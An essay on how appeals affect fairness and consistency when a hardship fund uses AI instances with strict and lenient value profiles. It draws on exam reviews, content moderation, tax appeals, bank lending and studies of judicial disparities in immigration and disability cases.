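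Something similar happens if the fund treats a successful appeal as a precedent. Ofqual requires exam boards that discover a failure in their assessment process through a review to find out whether it affected other students. A fund could likewise go back through its old refusals after the care worker's appeal, find the neighbour's file and pay him as well. This is an excellent rule for factual mistakes, and with AI instances it would take little work to apply. But if the fund applied it to differences of values, each successful appeal would settle a contested question. The strict profile would gradually stop deciding anything, and distributional pluralism would remain only on questions that nobody had yet appealed.

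A more ambitious reply is that the disagreement itself is a reason to grant the application. The fund's rule excludes people who can "reasonably" meet the cost. If one fair reading of that word excludes the care worker and another does not, the fund has not shown that the rule excludes her, and it has to show this because it wants to turn her away. It should therefore refuse only when both readings lead to a refusal. Courts that require a unanimous jury to convict rely on a related idea, that the burden falls on the side seeking to do harm. On this view, the lenient reviewer's answer is useful even if the strict instance made no mistake, because it is evidence that the case is open to reasonable dispute.

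This is the best answer to the claim that a reviewer with other values is useless, but it depends on three conditions. The fund would have to run both profiles on every file, since otherwise it would discover the disagreement only in the cases of people who appealed, and the neighbour's complaint would apply again. A wrongful refusal has to be worse than a wrongful grant, which is plausible for rent arrears but not for a licence to carry a gun. And the lenient profile has to be a reasonable reading of the rule, because anyone can create disagreement by writing a profile that grants everything. Even then, a fund that resolves every doubt in the applicant's favour has adopted a lenient policy, and residents who hold the strict view could fairly say that their values no longer count. The respondents who wanted students to have the highest mark possible made a version of the argument for resolving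 doubt in the applicant's favour, and Ofqual did not accept it.

People who prefer error-only review can also give a reviewer with different values a smaller role. A lenient instance can find evidence that the strict one missed, and it may be quicker to notice when a refusal was stricter than the rule allows. It could still change the decision only if it found an error, so it could not replace one defensible judgement with another. However, an instance told to favour applicants may find the strict view unreasonable far too often. It would help to have the lenient instance point out possible errors and a third instance, working only from the fund's rule, decide whether they are errors.

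An individual appeal is the wrong place to fix the strict profile if it misstates what the city wants. Ofqual similarly says that an exam board that finds a fault in a mark scheme should deal with it outside the review process, since reviewers can judge only by the scheme they have. The city could likewise count how often its profiles disagree on what "reasonably" requires, and then amend the rule for everyone.

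### Whose answer stands

The fund still has to decide what happens when the reviewer and the first instance disagree. It could follow the reviewer's decision, or it could pay if either instance would pay. Both rules give the care worker the same result, because a one-sided appeal always begins with a refusal, so the reviewer can disagree only by deciding to pay.

The two rules give different results when the decision is an amount. Suppose the strict instance had offered her £200 because it thought her £700 should cover the rest. If the reviewer's answer stands, an appeal could get her £900 or leave her with nothing. If she keeps the better of the two answers, she has nothing to lose, and everyone with a partial award should appeal. Exam marks can go down on review, which in principle discourages hopeful requests, but candidates seldom lose a grade. According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking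 and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*, schools challenged 58,830 AS and A level grades in summer 2025, of which 24.0% went up and fewer than 0.1% went down. This imbalance does not prove that reviewers are generous, because schools choose which grades to challenge, and a candidate just below a boundary is more likely to go up a grade than down. If a fund's applicants could see figures like these, the risk of a lower award would be unlikely to deter them from appealing.

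The remaining option is to give a third instance the casting vote when the strict instance refuses and the lenient one would grant. This prevents one unusually generous reviewer from overturning a sound refusal, but the outcome then depends on whether the third instance is strict and refuses the care worker, or lenient and pays her. If the fund draws the third instance at random, and 60% of its instances are lenient, her appeal has a 60% chance of succeeding. Although this uses more chance to settle a disagreement about chance, it reflects the public's division of opinion better than the other rules do.

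Extra deciders are more useful against mistakes, if they don't all make the same ones. In the most accurate method in Ofqual's study, two examiners marked a script blind and then agreed on a mark together. This put 86% of scripts within two marks of the benchmark, compared with 74% for the original marks. It beat an ordinary review by only about 5 or 6 scripts in 100, and part of that lead may be an artefact, because the benchmark included the blind marks the pairs started from. The regulator's *Review of double marking research* also notes that recent studies find double marking only slightly more reliable than single marking. This evidence doesn't show what a fund should do when its deciders agree on every fact but still disagree on the decision.

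The appeal could also be settled by formal argument. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue in which the institution defends its decision and the applicant objects. Each side answers the other's last point, and the first without a strong enough reply loses. The care worker could argue that the decision is unfair, that it rests on a factual mistake, or that the fund said yes to someone just like her. In a fund with two profiles the last argument is very powerful, because on every contested file a lenient instance either has granted such a case or would. Dignum and colleagues let each institution define which arguments it will hear, and note that people could contest that list too. A fund that accepted the argument from similar cases would more or less have agreed to grant whenever either profile grants. The proposal is conceptual, and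 the paper reports no trial.

### Second looks already in use

In *second-look lending*, another model or a partner lender rescores an application that a lender's usual model rejected, and may approve it on different terms, often at a higher price. This resembles an opposite-profile review in that the second lender may accept more risk. But that lender puts up its own money and charges for the risk, so its approval does not imply that the refusal was wrong, and repayment records eventually show whether the approval was a good decision. The care worker's fund, by contrast, has one pot of money, and no later event will show whether she could "reasonably" have spent her savings.

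Meta uses AI for second opinions at an earlier stage, before any appeal. In January 2025 it announced that it had begun using language models "to provide a second opinion on some content before we take enforcement actions", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Users don't have to ask for this check, so for the content it covers, it doesn't favour people who complain over people who don't. However, the check doesn't apply different values. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* presents the company's Community Standards as the one set of rules that its systems enforce. Users can still appeal afterwards, and people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

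Meta claims that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human moderators and catch 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on a Financial Times report. The figures come from Meta's own tests, which compare a model with a person, so they cannot show how often a second review changes the first decision or whether the change is an improvement. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has asked for more openness about such assessments. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board warns that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. If one model misjudges a post for those reasons, the model that checks it may well do the same.

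## What appeals do to the overall spread of decisions

Suppose 200 people each apply to the hardship fund for £900. The fund randomly assigns 100 to a strict instance, which pays 30 of them, and 100 to a lenient one, which pays 70 of them. The *gap* is the difference in final grant rate between applicants first assigned to a lenient decider and those first assigned to a strict one. Before anyone appeals, the gap is 40 percentage points.

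Nobody seems to have measured how an appeal between value profiles changes this gap, but the effect follows from a few assumptions. Random assignment gives both instances the same mix of cases. A profile always gives the same answer on the same file, and applicants add nothing new when they appeal. The earlier refusal doesn't influence the reviewer's decision. An applicant needs only one grant decision to be paid, and the fund has enough money to pay.

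### When every refused applicant appeals

Let *s* be the share of all cases the strict profile would grant, *l* the share the lenient profile would grant, and *b* the share both would grant. Here *s* is 30% and *l* is 70%.

Suppose the strict profile would approve a share *s* of applicants, the lenient profile a share *l*, and both a share *b*. Under opposite-profile review, applicants refused by the strict instance go to a lenient reviewer, which approves the share *l* − *b* that only the lenient profile would approve. This brings the final rate to *s* + *l* − *b*. Applicants who start with the lenient instance are approved at rate *l*, and another *s* − *b* are approved on appeal, giving the same total. The gap between the two groups disappears because everyone gets a grant if either profile would give them one.

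The overlap *b* determines how generous the fund becomes. The table compares two possibilities.

| Cases out of 100 | Lenient profile grants everything the strict one does | The two profiles' grants are statistically independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both would grant | 30 | 21 |
| Only the lenient would grant | 40 | 49 |
| Only the strict would grant | 0 | 9 |
| Neither would grant | 30 | 21 |
| **Final grants** | **70** | **79** |

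In the first column, the lenient standard becomes the fund's rule, and the strict instance only makes some people ask twice. In the second, the fund ends up more generous than either profile, which happens if the strict profile sometimes pays where the lenient one refuses. For example, a resident may have spent all her savings on a new boiler in June and still owe £900. The strict instance pays because she used her own money first, while the lenient instance refuses because, by its standard, there is no crisis to prevent.

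If the profiles never granted the same case, the final rate would reach 100%. Two profiles that read the same files under the same rule should grant some of the same cases, so a final rate between 70% and 79% seems more likely. The operator could also get *b* from the trial run on old files described earlier.

Without appeals, the fund makes 100 grants to its 200 applicants and spends £90,000. If every refused applicant appeals, it makes 140 grants for £126,000 in the first case, or 158 for £142,200 in the second. Sending more files to the strict instance first would save nothing, because the final rate is the same whichever profile comes first. To spend less, the fund would have to tighten the profiles or limit appeals.

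Reviewing only for errors would cost much less but leave most of the gap. If every first decision was defensible, the reviewer would change nothing and the gap would stay at 40 points.

### When only some of them appeal

*Take-up* is the share of refused applicants who appeal. Suppose it is the same share *a* after strict and lenient refusals, and the people who appeal have the same chance of winning as those who don't. The final rate is then *s* + *a*(*l* − *b*) for applicants who started with the strict instance and *l* + *a*(*s* − *b*) for those who started with the lenient one. The overlap cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so the gap is

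(1 − *a*)(*l* − *s*).

If a quarter of refused applicants appeal, the gap falls from 40 points to 30. Half of them would have to appeal to cut it to 20.

People with better cases may be more likely to appeal, which would close more of the gap. Suppose the lenient profile grants everything the strict one does. The strict instance refuses 70 of its 100 applicants, and at 25% take-up an average of 17.5 appeal. If they are typical of the people it refused, 10 of them win. If the lenient profile would pay all of them, all 17.5 win, and the gap falls to 22.5 points instead of 30. How much the gap closes therefore depends on take-up among people who would win, which the fund can estimate by running the other profile on refusals that nobody appealed.

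A randomly drawn reviewer narrows the gap less. If half the pool is strict and half lenient, half of all appeals return to the profile that already refused, and it refuses again. The gap becomes (1 − *a*/2)(*l* − *s*), so even if everyone appeals, 20 of the 40 points remain.

The two groups may also appeal at different rates. Suppose 10% of people refused by the strict instance appeal, compared with 50% of those refused by the lenient instance. With independent grants, the final rates are 34.9% and 74.5%. The gap is almost unchanged, although the fund has paid for more grants in both groups. The next table compares the designs when the two profiles' grants are independent.

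| Review and take-up | Final rate, strict first | Final rate, lenient first | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 30.0% | 70.0% | 40.0 |
| Opposite profile, all appeal | 79.0% | 79.0% | 0 |
| Opposite profile, 25% appeal | 42.3% | 72.3% | 30.0 |
| Random reviewer, all appeal | 54.5% | 74.5% | 20.0 |
| Random reviewer, 25% appeal | 36.1% | 71.1% | 35.0 |
| Opposite profile, 10% appeal after strict refusals and 50% after lenient ones | 34.9% | 74.5% | 39.6 |

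An appeal can even widen the gap. Let *a*_S be take-up after strict refusals and *a*_L take-up after lenient ones. The gap widens when

*a*_L(*s* − *b*) > *a*_S(*l* − *b*),

which means that appeals add more grants to the group that started with the lenient instance. In the example, people refused by the lenient instance would have to appeal more than 5.4 times as often as people refused by the strict one. That is a demanding condition, because a lenient reviewer finds many more cases to grant than a strict one does. If the lenient profile already grants everything the strict one would, widening is impossible, since nobody can win an appeal from a lenient refusal to a strict reviewer.

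A more realistic danger is that appeals will fail to narrow the gap. The legal scholar David Hausman found that people ordered deported by harsh American immigration judges seldom appealed.

### A measured case of one-sided appeals

Property tax appeals in Cook County, Illinois, offer some evidence on what happens when better-off people appeal more. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied the algorithm that values the county's homes for tax. Owners who think the value is too high can appeal to the assessor and then to a Board of Review. Nearly all changes on appeal are reductions, as the Board raised the assessor's value for only 0.01% of properties.

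About 13% of owners appealed to the assessor in a typical year between 2021 and 2024, and half of them ended up with a lower assessed value. An owner whose home was assessed at about 2.7 times the value of another was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, after appealing, 23 points more likely to win. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less often and were less likely to hire a professional, but those who appealed won somewhat larger reductions.

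This pattern hardly changed the county's tendency to overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones, though it could easily have worsened it and made the tax less fair. Liu measured the tendency with a slope, where zero means that cheap and expensive homes are treated alike. In Chicago in 2020, the slope was −0.430 before appeals and −0.433 after them. The new algorithm then moved it 0.216 towards zero, both in the values first mailed to owners and in the final values after both stages of appeal.

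One likely reason is that appeals removed little from the total, an average of 1.2% across homes sold between 2018 and 2022. Liu did not compare strict and lenient assessors, and a hardship fund has no outside check comparable to a home's sale price. The findings do suggest that who appeals matters less to the overall spread when few decisions change, but they offer less reassurance about a fund in which an appeal is worth £900 or nothing.

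### Fewer wrongful refusals, more wrongful grants

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways to organise the people who choose among projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project needs approval at every level. In a *polyarchy*, separate units make their own decisions, and one may accept what another has rejected. A one-sided appeal works like a polyarchy of two if every refused applicant uses it. If the fund instead reviewed its grants and let its refusals stand, it would have a hierarchy.

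Suppose every application either deserves a grant or doesn't, and two deciders each independently get 20% of each kind wrong. In a polyarchy, a deserving applicant is refused only if both deciders are wrong, so wrongful refusals fall from 20% of deserving applications to 4%. But an undeserving applicant has two chances to benefit from a mistake, so wrongful grants rise from 20% of undeserving applications to 36%. In a hierarchy, the figures are reversed, with 36% of deserving applications refused and 4% of undeserving ones granted. The better choice depends on how many applications are undeserving and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

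Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees and weighed the benefit of further evaluations against their cost. An evaluation by an AI instance costs little, so the fund's main expense would be the extra grants.

Shared mistakes weaken both effects. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applied the same framework to 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 language models, which judged, for example, whether evidence supported a claim or whether a program was correct. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation between the hidden scores assumed to lie behind the votes (the *latent correlation*) was about 0.6. At a 20% error rate, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between the votes. The second decider would then reduce wrongful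 refusals to about 10% instead of 4%, and raise wrongful grants to about 30% instead of 36%.

When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, the median latent correlation was 1.00, which is further evidence that models mostly repeat their answers. They did not give the models different value profiles, and all their tasks had known right answers.

The trade-off is harder to judge when the deciders disagree about values. If the lenient profile grants everything the strict one does, a full appeal gives grants to 40 of the 70 applicants the strict instance refused. Those 40 refusals were mistakes by the lenient profile's standard, but the 40 new grants are mistakes by the strict profile's. Using the framework to weigh the two kinds of mistake requires first settling which applicants deserve the money, and the two profiles disagree about that.

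### Borrowers who try another bank

Banks have long faced a similar problem, because if one bank refuses a borrower, the borrower can apply to another. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, analysed a market in which each bank uses its own imperfect test. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average creditworthiness of those who pass falls.

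*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) gives formulas for the size of the effect. Suppose 50 of 100 borrowers are good risks, and each bank independently judges each borrower correctly 90% of the time. A single bank lends to 50 people, 5 of them bad risks. If those refused apply to a second bank, 59 people get loans in total, and nine or ten of them are bad risks. With twenty banks, about 94 get loans, and 44 are bad risks. Almost all the good borrowers have a loan after two applications, so further applications mostly help people the banks were right to refuse.

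This effect disappears when all banks use the same test, because a borrower who fails it at one bank fails it at every other. In Shaffer's calculation, twenty banks sharing one test with 53% accuracy would have the same loss rate as twenty banks with separate tests that were each 90% accurate. But with a shared test, a good borrower who is wrongly rejected by one bank can't get a loan from another, which is the problem of algorithmic monoculture.

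Shaffer looked for the effect in American bank records from 1986 to 1995. A new bank should attract a backlog of people other banks have already refused. New banks in their third to sixth years wrote off loans at roughly twice the rate of mature banks, and the difference lasted until about the tenth year. In a separate 1990 sample of nearly 3,000 mature banks, those in cities with more banks also wrote off a larger share of their loans.

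Both patterns fit the theory, but Shaffer acknowledged other explanations. New banks may still be learning, although regulators require them to hire experienced staff. Stronger competition may also lead banks to lend more freely. The link with the number of banks appeared for commercial loans but not for consumer loans, where lenders often rely on the same credit records. This fits the idea that shared tests reduce the effect, but other differences between the two kinds of loan could also explain it.

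The extra lending may have been worthwhile despite the additional write-offs. Household incomes grew faster in cities with more banks, and Shaffer could not rule out that the additional loans helped. Likewise, the extra grants a fund makes on appeal might prevent evictions that cost the city far more than £900. To find out, the city would have to track people who won on appeal and compare them with similar people who didn't.

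Shaffer also expected borrowers to stop applying after several refusals, because each application takes time and each refusal makes success look less likely. A fund that allows only one appeal sets such a limit itself. If it allowed repeated appeals to randomly drawn instances, half of them lenient, the care worker would have an 87.5% chance of a grant within three decisions and a 97% chance within five. In the model Li and Hai used, a panel that needs only one approval eventually accepts everything as more members are added, unless the members' errors are perfectly correlated.

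### Matching a divided public

Distributional pluralism applies to each question separately, so its conflict with appeals is clearest on a single file. Suppose residents split evenly over whether to pay the care worker, and the fund makes half its instances lenient to match. Without an appeal, half of applicants whose files match hers get £900.

If everyone the fund refuses appeals to a randomly drawn instance, half of them win, and the grant rate rises to 75%. Under opposite-profile review, the rate rises to 100%, because every strict refusal goes to a lenient reviewer. The fund would then pay everyone in her position, even though half the public would refuse her.

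More generally, if a share *h* of the public would grant a file, appealing every refusal to a random instance produces a grant rate of *h* + (1 − *h*)*h*. The increase, *h*(1 − *h*), is largest when the public is evenly split, so appeals distort the spread of decisions most on the questions where people disagree most.

The fund could compensate by making its instances stricter. To still grant 50% overall when everyone who is refused appeals to a random reviewer, it needs a grant rate *p* of about 29% at each stage, since 1 − (1 − *p*)² must equal 50%. The table below shows the same calculation for other divisions of opinion, and the results of a majority vote among three randomly drawn instances.

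| Share of the public that would grant | Rate after full random appeal | Rate needed at each stage to restore the public's share | Rate under majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 51% | 16% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 29% | 50% |
| 70% | 91% | 45% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 97.2% |

This correction works only if the reviewers become stricter too. If the reviewing pool stayed evenly split, the fund would have to refuse everyone the first time to end at 50%. If everyone who is refused appeals to a reviewer with the opposite profile, no mix of strict and lenient first instances can restore 50%, because a lenient reviewer will pay anyone a strict instance refuses.

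The correction also depends on how many refused applicants appeal. If only a quarter do, each stage should grant about 44%, not 29%. A fund that chose 29% because it expected everyone to appeal would end at about 34%. Even a fund that predicted the number of appeals correctly would treat people who appeal better than people who don't. At a rate of 29%, the care worker has a 50% chance if she is willing to appeal, while her neighbour who accepts the first answer has a 29% chance. The correction effectively takes grants from people who don't appeal and gives them to people who do. Automatic review of every refusal would avoid this.

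### Why a majority vote also changes the spread

A majority vote treats grants and refusals alike, so an even split stays at 50%. But if 70% of the public would grant a file, a majority of three randomly drawn instances grants it 78.4% of the time. The file is then refused only 21.6% of the time, although 30% of the public would refuse it, and larger panels make this worse.

The vote doesn't need three decisions on every file. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. On six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and forecasting, this was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a vote of three people and cut the cost of deciding by 28% to 44%. Those questions have right answers, so giving the majority more weight can make the result more accurate.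 On a file like the care worker's, it would only make the more common opinion win more often.

In the casting vote discussed earlier, a random third instance settles a disagreement between a strict instance and a lenient one. This is not a full majority vote if only refusals can be appealed. On the evenly divided file, half the applicants are approved at once. The other half go to a lenient reviewer, which disagrees with the refusal, and the third instance then approves half of them. In total, 75% of applicants are approved, the same as with a single random reviewer.

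### The conflict between consistency and representation

If nobody can appeal, two people with the evenly divided file have a 50% chance of getting different answers, by the formula given earlier. A full appeal to a random reviewer reduces that chance to 37.5% by raising the grant rate to 75%, and opposite-profile review reduces it to zero by paying everyone with that file. If the fund then makes its instances stricter to bring the grant rate back to 50%, the chance returns to 50% too.

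However the appeal is designed, if the final answers on a file split in the same proportions as the public, identical applicants will get different answers as often as two randomly chosen residents would disagree. An appeal can make the fund more consistent on a disputed file only by moving its answers away from the public's proportions.

The fund could remove chance from the choice of instance by sending every file like the care worker's to a strict instance first and letting refused applicants appeal to a lenient one. If half appealed, half would get grants. But the money would then go to the people most willing to complain, which seems a worse basis for a hardship grant than a random draw.

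An evaluation that looks only at the gap can also miss a good deal of chance in the outcomes. Suppose the fund sent every decision, including its grants, to a randomly drawn reviewer whose answer replaced the first. The first decision would no longer affect the outcome, so the gap would be zero. But the evenly divided file would still succeed half the time, depending entirely on which reviewer the applicant drew.

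### Which human decisions to match

Whether the fund should correct for appeals depends on how it measured public opinion. If a survey asked residents whether the care worker should get £900, they were judging the outcome, so the final grant rate is the natural one to match. If the fund matched only its first decisions to the survey, it would pay people in her position much more often than residents wanted.

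If the figure came from the first decisions of human caseworkers, matching the AI's first decisions to it makes more sense. Those caseworkers' refusals were also open to appeal, so the human office may have made more grants in the end than its first decisions suggest. Some caseworkers may have refused doubtful applications more readily because they knew an appeal was available. Adding an AI appeal would reproduce the human outcome only if a similar share of refused applicants appealed and the reviewers applied similar standards. If human reviewers corrected only errors, an opposite-profile review would make the AI fund considerably more generous than the office it copied.

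There is also a case for matching first decisions to a survey and accepting that final outcomes will differ from it. On this view, distributional pluralism concerns who gets to decide. A jury drawn at random can represent the public even though a unanimity rule produces fewer convictions than a poll of the same people would. Similarly, the city could choose representative instances and decide, as a separate policy, that doubts should favour the applicant. It would still have to answer the earlier objection from residents who hold the strict view.

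## What appeals have done to disparities among human judges

The formulas above treat take-up as a number the fund can look up. In American immigration courts, the judge who makes the first decision also influences who appeals, which is partly why appeals have done little to reduce the large differences between judges.

### Harsh and generous immigration judges

An immigration judge decides whether a person the government wants to deport may stay. The losing side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and an immigrant who loses there can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. The immigration courts and the Board are both part of the Justice Department. Hausman (2016), in *The failure of immigration appeals*, followed cases through all three levels using a government database he obtained under freedom of information law. According to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process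 lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows*, he tracked decisions in more than two million cases between the early 1990s and 2014, and studied only immigrants who stayed out of custody during their proceedings.

Hausman called a judge harsh if the judge deported more people than the average for the same court. He compared judges within a court because courts in different cities receive different cases. Courts did not assign cases to judges purely at random, so he adjusted for that. In some courts, the choice of judge changed a person's chance of deportation by up to 40 percentage points. The average difference was smaller, but still about three times as large as the difference among federal judges deciding whether to send a convicted criminal to prison.

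Neither the Board nor the courts of appeals were more likely to reverse a harsh judge's removal order than a generous judge's. Yet if harsh judges deport people whom their colleagues would have let stay, the Board should have overturned more of their orders.

Hausman's explanation is that harsh judges also decide cases quickly. A lawyer costs thousands of dollars, and an immigrant may need months to raise the money or find a cheaper one. Some judges let cases run up to two years longer, on average, than other judges in the same court. Immigrants assigned to a slower judge are therefore more likely to have a lawyer by the time of the decision. Those without lawyers rarely appeal, so the Board seldom sees the orders that harsh judges issue early in a case.

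Here is an invented example of how this can make the Board look even-handed. Suppose a harsh judge orders the deportation of 80 people out of 100, and 60 of them have no lawyer and don't appeal. Ten of the other 20 appeal, and one wins. A generous judge orders the deportation of 50 people out of 100, but 40 of them have lawyers, 20 appeal and two win. The Board has reversed 10% of the appealed orders from each judge. Yet 79 of the harsh judge's cases now end in deportation and 48 of the generous judge's, so the difference has grown from 30 to 31. Uneven use of appeals can widen a gap in this way, and it arises here because the first judge affects people's access to lawyers.

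The government can also appeal when a judge lets someone stay. It does so less than a tenth as often as immigrants do, but in those appeals the Board reversed generous judges more often than harsh ones. This fits Hausman's explanation, since the government has its own lawyers whichever judge hears the case. It may also be because the government can pick the few decisions it thinks weakest. Either way, the Board could apparently tell generous judges from harsh ones when the right cases reached it. These reversals narrowed the differences between judges, but only by making more people deportable.

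The Board's standard of review added to the problem. The Board upheld a judge's refusal to postpone a hearing unless the immigrant could show that the refusal had caused actual harm and affected the outcome. But an immigrant who had no time to find a lawyer can hardly show what the lawyer would have found. Hausman proposed looking only at procedure: whether the person acted reasonably, how much the delay would inconvenience the court, and how many postponements the judge had already allowed.

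He also suggested simpler forms. At the time, an immigrant asking to stay because deportation would cause a close relative exceptional hardship had to complete eight pages in English or attach a certified translation. The immigrant also had to pay a $100 fee, unless the judge waived it, and prove they had delivered copies to the government's lawyer. Complicated paperwork gives judges another way to differ, because some may accept an application that nearly meets these requirements while others insist on every item.

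His proposal most relevant to AI appeals is that the Board should review a random sample of cases as well as those people appeal. He was particularly interested in decisions to grant or refuse postponements. These usually follow a short exchange in the courtroom, so the Board could check many of them from transcripts before they did any damage. Judges who expected such checks might also become more careful. The idea was untested in immigration courts, but the Social Security system, discussed below, already did something similar.

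The immigration courts have changed a good deal since 2014. Caplow (2026) reports that they have lost more than 100 experienced judges, and that the Trump administration hired 134 permanent and 22 temporary judges between February 2025 and May 2026. The recruits were overwhelmingly enforcement lawyers, former prosecutors and people with military careers. Only three had obvious experience representing immigrants.

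Evidence from Trump's first term suggests that such appointments do not change the spread of decisions. Hausman, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication*, found that the judges he appointed in that term were no more likely than their colleagues to order deportation. They attribute this to career staff taking part in hiring, and warn that this check may not last.

In February 2026 the government also issued an interim rule changing the Board's appeal procedures (91 Fed. Reg. 5267). The Center for Gender and Refugee Studies, an advocacy group, asked for the rule's complete withdrawal, arguing that it is unlawful and will cause undue hardship to asylum seekers who want a judge's decision reviewed. Its comment is a legal argument and doesn't measure the rule's effects. If Hausman is right, any new obstacle to appealing would probably hurt people without lawyers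 most, and the Board already sees too few of their cases.

### When the reviewers disagree too

The result of an appeal can also depend on who decides it, because the people who hear appeals disagree with one another too. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found large differences between decision-makers at every level of the American asylum system, from the officers who hear claims first to the federal courts of appeals. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another.

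In Canada, a person whose refugee claim fails needs a Federal Court judge's permission before the court will review the refusal. Rehaag (2012), in *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations*, examined more than 23,000 requests for review. One judge gave permission in under 2% of cases and another in more than 75%. For many applicants, the choice of judge decided whether the court would review their refusal.

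The same problem occurs in American disability benefits. Krent and Morris studied the federal judges and magistrates who hear appeals from Social Security's own judges, and found them inconsistent in the same way as the judges they review. Krent and Morris suggest that the outcome may depend heavily on who gets the appeal.

A state agency makes the first decision on a Social Security disability claim, and a claimant who loses can appeal to one of about 1,500 administrative law judges. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed 3.3 million of these judges' decisions from 2007 to 2015. Its report *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimates that a typical claim had a 42% chance of success before a judge near the strict end of the range (the 5th percentile) and an 88% chance before one near the generous end (the 95th).

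That 46-point difference remained after GAO adjusted for factors such as the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office and local unemployment. The data did not record how severe each impairment was, but the agency assigns these cases to judges at random, so severity should roughly even out across judges.

A hardship fund that drew its reviewers at random from instances this varied would likewise move much of the chance to the appeal.

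### Where review may have narrowed the differences

Social Security offers some contrary evidence. GAO estimated that the range between strict and generous judges fell from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, though it could not establish whether the change was statistically significant. Officials gave several possible reasons. In 2011 the agency began reviewing a random sample of decisions to award benefits, which nobody had checked before, and a fraud case involving a judge drew public attention. Better data also let the agency monitor judges more closely.

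*A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the reviews worked. From 2010, staff at the Appeals Council, the body above the judges, randomly sampled between 3,500 and 7,100 decisions a year and recorded any errors. If the data showed something unusual about a judge's decisions, a team of lawyers reviewed at least 60 of that judge's cases and wrote a report. These focused reviews were meant to tell the judge what had gone wrong and to offer training on it, and they almost never changed the result for the claimant. When nearly all judges had trouble with the same policy, the Council took this as a sign that the policy was unclear.

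The random sample complemented appeals because it consisted mainly of awards. Only claimants who lose have a reason to complain, so without the sample nobody would have looked at an overly generous judge. The fund's one-sided appeal also misses overly generous decisions.

Ray and Lubbers report that judges at both extremes became less common, and that the share of appeals in which the Council sent a case back fell from 21.8% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2014. Ray was a senior judge on the Council and played a central part in the reforms, so he was not a neutral observer. The share could also have fallen because the judges had improved or because the Council had become more willing to leave their decisions alone.

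The federal courts provide an outside check on the judges' decisions. The cases they sent back to the agency equalled 49.5% of new court cases in 2010 and 37.2% in 2013, but rose back to 47.4% in 2014. If the judges' decisions had become much sounder, the improvement would probably have lasted.

*Reviewing Administrative Review* is less favourable to the Council. It covers nearly four million decisions from 2010 to 2014 and proposes three tests of whether an appeals system works. Claimants should appeal more often against harsh judges, reviewers should reverse those judges more often, and judges should grant more claims after being reversed. On average, the Council failed the second test because it did not distinguish between harsh and generous judges.

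According to the article, the Council defers too much because it cannot reconsider the facts as a whole, and too little because it must reverse decisions for harmless errors. A harsh judge's refusals could therefore be upheld if they are carefully written, while a generous judge's sound refusal could be reversed for omitting a required paragraph. An error-only review of hardship fund decisions could have the same effect if the reviewer found missing reasons easier to spot than unreasonably strict ones.

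The two accounts can both be true. Individual appeals may have done little to restrain harsh judges, while the sampling and feedback did a bit more. But an improvement of 5 points in eight years is small, and GAO found that the agency, which spent at least $11 million on its reviews in 2016, had never properly evaluated them.

Review by the courts could not have had much direct effect in any case. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* defends the courts' role but reports that they review only 3% of Social Security judges' decisions. If the courts reviewed 3% of every judge's decisions and turned them all into awards, no judge's award rate would rise by more than three percentage points. For a larger effect, judges would have to decide differently because of the courts' rulings.

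Federal sentencing is the best-known example of judges' decisions diverging after review became looser. Sentencing guidelines once bound federal judges, and in 2003 Congress told appeal courts to examine departures from them afresh. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* and limited appeal courts to deciding whether a sentence was reasonable. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used records of almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges had doubled since *Booker*. Because *Booker* loosened both the guidelines and the review, this comparison cannot show how much of the earlier consistency came from appeals.

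In the immigration courts, the wording of a rule seems to matter a lot. The Attorney General can reverse a Board decision and bind every immigration judge to the new ruling. Hausman and colleagues found that categorical rulings, such as one that made asylum hard to obtain for victims of gang and domestic violence, had a large and immediate effect on judges' decisions. When a ruling raised a standard but left judges to apply it, their decisions did not change straight away. The study measured how decisions shifted overall, not whether disparities among judges narrowed. Still, there is little reason to expect much change if a fund's reviewer only tells strict instances to be "more reasonable".

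### Inspectors who checked each other's work

The best-designed study of review tested food-safety inspectors rather than judges. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Half the inspectors took part in peer review. According to Stanford Law School, they spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. The pairs took turns leading inspections, scored violations independently, and then discussed where they had differed.

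The health inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, even though they had just inspected the same kitchen. In weekly sessions, the department used these disagreements to find the parts of the health code that caused trouble, and wrote guidance and training on them.

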